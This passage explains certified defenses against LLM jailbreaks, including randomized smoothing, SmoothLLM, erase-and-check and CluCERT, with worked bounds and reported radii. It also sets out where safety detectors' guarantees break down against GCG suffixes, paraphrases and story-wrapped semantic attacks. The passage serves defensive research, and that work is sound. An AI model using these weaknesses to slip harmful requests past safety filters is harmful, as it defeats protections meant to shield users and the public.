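R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is 2.33σ for p = 0.99, 0.25σ for p = 0.6, and zero for p = 0.5. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 100 pixels by a tenth of their range.

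The proof considers every classifier that correctly labels a share p of the original picture's noisy copies, and finds the one that does worst on the altered picture. The real classifier could be this one, so p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius than the proof gives. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

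### An example with hidden tokens

For text, the noise can hide tokens instead of shifting pixels. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and a detector (a model that labels prompts harmful or harmless) receives a random 30 of them. Its detection probability p is the share of such samples that it labels harmful. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if p is above one half.

Now an attacker replaces d tokens. If the same 30 positions are visible in both prompts and none of them holds a replaced token, the detector sees identical text and gives the same answer. The attacker can therefore affect only the draws that show at least one replaced token. Their share is

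Δ(d) = 1 − C(100 − d, 30) / C(100, 30).

In the worst case, the detector flags the original prompt in all of these draws and the altered prompt in none of them. The detection probability after the attack is therefore at least p − Δ(d), and the certificate holds if this bound exceeds one half.

| Tokens replaced | Δ with 30 visible | p must exceed | Δ with 10 visible | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
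| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.51 | impossible | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.89 | impossible | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.93 | impossible | 0.53 | impossible |

With 30 visible tokens, a detection probability of 0.99 certifies one replacement, because the probability is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.69. It does not certify two, because the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.48. Even a detector that flags every draw could not certify two.

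The certificate guarantees that, for every possible one-token replacement, a single draw flags the prompt with probability at least 0.69. By the binomial formula, a ten-copy vote that counts ties as harmful catches each of these prompts at least 94% of the time.

The developer also has to estimate p. Ten unanimous votes show only that p is above 0.74 at 95% confidence, which is too low to certify even one replacement. Fourteen unanimous votes would raise that lower bound above the required 0.80.

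Showing the detector only 10 tokens would certify six replacements at p = 0.99, and it would take 133 unanimous votes to show that p is high enough. But the detector may no longer recognize harm in so little text. If a request is recognizably harmful only when two particular tokens are both visible, both appear in 8.8% of draws of 30 tokens and 0.9% of draws of 10. The detection probability can reach 0.99 only if many different parts of the prompt reveal the harm.

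### Likelihood ratios and the knapsack bound

SmoothLLM replaces characters instead of hiding them, so the original and altered prompts can produce the same noisy copy even when the changed position is visible. Chen and colleagues calculate a bound that covers this noise too. For each noisy copy, they use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that copy from the altered prompt divided by the probability of getting it from the original.

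Suppose the attacker changes one character, the alphabet has 100 characters, and the noise replaces each character with a different one 10% of the time. The noisy copies fall into three groups.

| Character at the changed position | Share of the original's copies | Share of the altered prompt's copies |
|---|---|---|
| The original one | 90% | 0.1% |
| The attacker's | 0.1% | 90% |
| Any of the other 98 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

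A detector with p = 0.99 misses 1% of the original's copies. In the worst case, these misses include the whole second group, which makes up only 0.1% of the original's copies but 90% of the altered prompt's. The remaining 0.9 percentage points come from the third group and add another 0.9 points to the share of the altered prompt's copies that the detector misses. The detector therefore flags at least 9.1% of the altered prompt's copies.

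This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which you pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. Here the items are groups of noisy copies. A group's weight is its share of the original's copies, its value is its share of the altered prompt's copies, and the limit is the 1% of the original's copies that the detector misses. If items can be divided, the best method is to take those with the most value per unit of weight first. The calculation depends on the number of changes, not on the length of the prompt. As with images, it is impossible to derive a stronger bound from p alone.

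If the noise hides each token independently with probability β, it hides all d changed tokens with probability β^d, and the bound simplifies to p − (1 − β^d). With β = 0.1, even a perfect detector is guaranteed a detection probability of only 1% after two changes and 0.1% after three.

### Certified radii for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues built detectors by instructing ordinary language models to label requests safe or unsafe. They added noise to 50 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection and had another model repair each prompt before the detector read it. The table gives the average number of substitutions, anywhere in the prompt, that each detector is certified to withstand at β = 0.1.

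| Detector | Noise hides tokens | Noise replaces tokens | Noise replaces characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |

The last column is in characters instead of tokens. The noise is modelled on SmoothLLM's, but the certificate applies to a detector that checks prompts, whereas SmoothLLM votes on answers.

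In a second experiment, on suffixes, Chen and colleagues leave the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, add 20 repetitions of a filler string to the end, and apply noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the average certified radius in this region is 6.41 token substitutions, and 5.26 characters with SmoothLLM's noise. A typical GCG suffix is much longer, at about 20 tokens or 96 characters. The certificate also covers only substitutions within the padded region, not an appended suffix of arbitrary length.

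These radii depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, about one in 22,000, look harmful. Chen and colleagues chose this value by testing harmless prompts with 100,000 noisy copies each. If none of a prompt's copies are flagged, the true false-alarm rate on noisy copies of that prompt is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence.

With token replacement, raising the threshold to 1% cuts the average radius across the three detectors from 1.63 to 0.79. The radius is zero at 10% and still zero at 50%, the threshold of a majority vote. The certificates therefore apply to a much stricter rule than SmoothLLM's. Similarly, in the example with 30 visible tokens, lowering the threshold from one half to 1% would raise the certificate from one replacement to ten.

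The low threshold is hard to use in practice. At the edge of the certified radius, the detector might flag only one copy in 22,000. With ten copies per run, only about one run in 2,200 would include a flagged copy, and an operator would need some 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of finding one. The certificate applies to the detector's decision with unlimited copies, so an operator who uses a few dozen gets much less protection.

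### Measured refusals under a strong attack

Chen and colleagues also tested defenses against an attacker who knows the model and the defense and can append 20 tokens to each of the 50 prompts. With most of the defenses that don't use randomness, models refused 0% to 2% of the prompts. With SmoothLLM, Vicuna refused 62%, Llama 3 64% and Llama 2 68%.

They treat these figures as loose upper limits on worst-case robustness, because randomness can hide a defense's weaknesses from an attacker's search. Their own search did not converge reliably against randomized defenses within 1,000 steps, so a high refusal rate may only mean that the search missed prompts a better one would find.

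The results are already much worse than those of earlier tests. Robey and colleagues measured a 1% GCG success rate on Vicuna with SmoothLLM, whereas here up to 38% of the prompts got something other than a refusal. Part of the difference may come from confused replies, which the phrase-search judge counts as jailbreaks, so the share of harmless answers could be higher than the 62% to 68% reported.

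The certified radii also apply to a detector's decision after a few substitutions, whereas the refusal rates measure a model's answers after 20 added tokens. The certificates don't cover suffixes that long, so SmoothLLM's true worst-case refusal rate could be anywhere between zero and about two thirds.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defense that provides a certificate without a vote. It removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defense treats the prompt as harmful.

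Suppose d is 20 and an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request. After 15 removals, the filter checks the request alone. If it classifies that request as harmful, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get the request past the filter.

The guaranteed detection rate therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which a developer can measure without any attack prompts. On AdvBench, Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier they had trained on prompts from the same collection. When d is 20, the filter has 21 chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, but the defense still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

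Other kinds of attack require many more checks. If the attacker can insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 1,800 versions to check. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, even a limit of three tokens requires checking about 167,000 versions.

Chen and colleagues describe erase-and-check as similar to smoothing with a tiny threshold, since one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Both methods rely on a detector that almost never flags harmless text. A majority vote cannot take advantage of such a detector, because it does not flag a prompt when only a minority of the copies are flagged.

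Erase-and-check protects against text added to an intact request. If the attacker rewords the request, none of the shortened versions that the filter checks will contain the original. Added text can also change what a prompt means. Chen and colleagues point out that a harmful request followed by "Do not answer this" may reasonably count as harmless, so a certificate that covers suffixes of any length would sometimes require the wrong answer.

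### Certificates from late 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods try to enlarge the certified radius or extend it to other kinds of change.

**Noise-augmented alignment.** A detector that sees few tokens needs to recognize harm in fragments. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Llama-3-8B on prompts with many of the user's tokens hidden and the surrounding template left visible. This training makes a high detection probability more plausible, but their reported certificates are not reliable.

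Their proof, like the example with hidden tokens, requires p to exceed Δ by more than one half, but their stated theorem requires only that p exceed Δ. With 30 of 100 tokens visible and p = 0.99, the stated version would certify 12 replacements instead of one. A counterexample is a detector that flags a prompt unless a replaced token is visible. After two replacements, it flags only 49% of draws, so the majority vote does not flag the prompt, although the stated theorem guarantees that it will.

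The reported radii do not fit either version. Cheng and colleagues give an average radius of 14.6 tokens when 70% of the tokens are visible. At that setting, a single changed token is visible in 70% of draws, so the proof certifies no changes. Even the stated theorem would certify at most seven with their 100,000 samples. SmoothLLM's certified accuracy against GCG also differs between the text and the tables, at 4.2% in one and 62.1% in the other.

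Their measured results do not depend on the theorem. GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Hiding more tokens lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, from 68.3% with 90% of tokens visible to 34.2% with 10% visible.

**Discrete-continuous smoothing.** A certificate that only counts changed tokens treats all replacements alike. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) also considers how far each replacement moves a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The method selects random subsets of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. To handle a suffix, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats the attack as replacing them, so it assumes the suffix has a fixed length. Measuring embedding distance helps most when the replacements have embeddings similar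 to the originals, but an attacker who writes a suffix can choose tokens with very different embeddings.

**CluCERT.** Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, replace random words with synonyms, group the resulting sentences by meaning, and count votes only from the largest group. With two labels, their condition is

p − γ · Δ(d) > 1/2,

where γ is a stability factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, this is the condition from the hidden-token example. If γ is 0.5, that example would certify ten replacements instead of one. A value below 1 assumes that visible changes often leave the answer alone, but an attacker looks for exactly those changes that do not. This brings back an assumption about the attack, much as the k-unstable definition does.

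The proof also requires that a hidden word not influence its replacement. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so it can carry the attacker's change into the text the model reads. On tasks that don't involve jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.58 words for classifying sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news and 1.16 for solving maths problems.

Some models read text and images together, and a harmless caption can become hateful beside a particular picture. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for the text and the image cannot simply be combined, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. They therefore derive a single likelihood-ratio bound for changes to both.

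Delattre and colleagues test it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for such inputs, with the same 0.0046% threshold that Chen and colleagues use. The certificate covers 3.07 tokens on average for suffixes but only 0.33 for substitutions anywhere in the text. These averages include only examples for which at least one of the methods they compared could certify something. They say the figure for substitutions is low because changing one or two tokens in an unsafe prompt is often enough to switch the decision.

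They also attacked the filter within the certified limits and reported a "safe" rate of about 74%, which they consider far below the 99.995% that would break the certificate. If that rate is the share of noisy copies that the filter labelled safe, the certificate held, but a majority vote would have let the prompts through.

### Why detectors are easier to certify than answers

Randomized smoothing needs a fixed set of labels to count. Seferis and colleagues point out that if each distinct answer counted as a label, the number of labels would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁴⁷⁰. Two noisy copies of a prompt would rarely get the same answer, so there would be no meaningful majority. A judge can label each answer "safe" or "harmful", but the certificate then also depends on the judge.

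Even with a perfect judge, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for a model that answers prompts. If the noise hides each token with probability 0.25 and an attacker changes two tokens, the guaranteed probability of a safe answer is at most 0.25², or about 6%. The same bound can be enough for a detector. A harmless prompt should almost never be flagged, so flags on 6% of copies are strong evidence of harm.

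Certifying a detector can still protect the main model's answers if the system refuses every flagged prompt before that model sees it, because a certified flag then rules out a harmful answer. The certificate gives no protection against harmful requests that the detector misses in the first place.

### Edit distance and semantic attacks

A semantic attack may wrap a request in a story of several hundred words or rewrite it entirely. Either change is far larger than two or even six token substitutions, so the certificate for the plain request does not cover it. Pratap and colleagues' 2026 audit found almost no benefit from SmoothLLM against such prompts, so its result does not contradict any certificate here.

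The noise can even make these attacks more successful. Chen and colleagues tested token replacement against ICA, an attack written in natural-looking text. Vicuna refused 66% of the prompts without a defense and 16% with token replacement.

A larger radius would not solve the problem, because edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. Changing one word, as in "hack into" to "log into", can make a harmful request harmless, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the request intact. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens in each AdvBench prompt whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning, and these sets averaged 3.12 tokens. An ideal detector should change its answer once those tokens are removed, so its radius would average at most 2.12. GPT-4o's certified radius of 2.02 is already close to that limit.

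In one test, the average certified radius exceeded the limit, rising to 2.76 when GPT-4o repaired prompts that had hidden tokens for the Llama 3 detector. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the important words have changed. The detector may then flag prompts that are no longer harmful, so a larger certified radius does not always mean a better detector.

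A developer could also certify the detector around a known semantic attack instead of the plain request. The certificate would cover versions of that attack with a few substituted words. A prompt that told the same story in different words would again fall outside the radius, so the developer would need a new certificate for each retelling.
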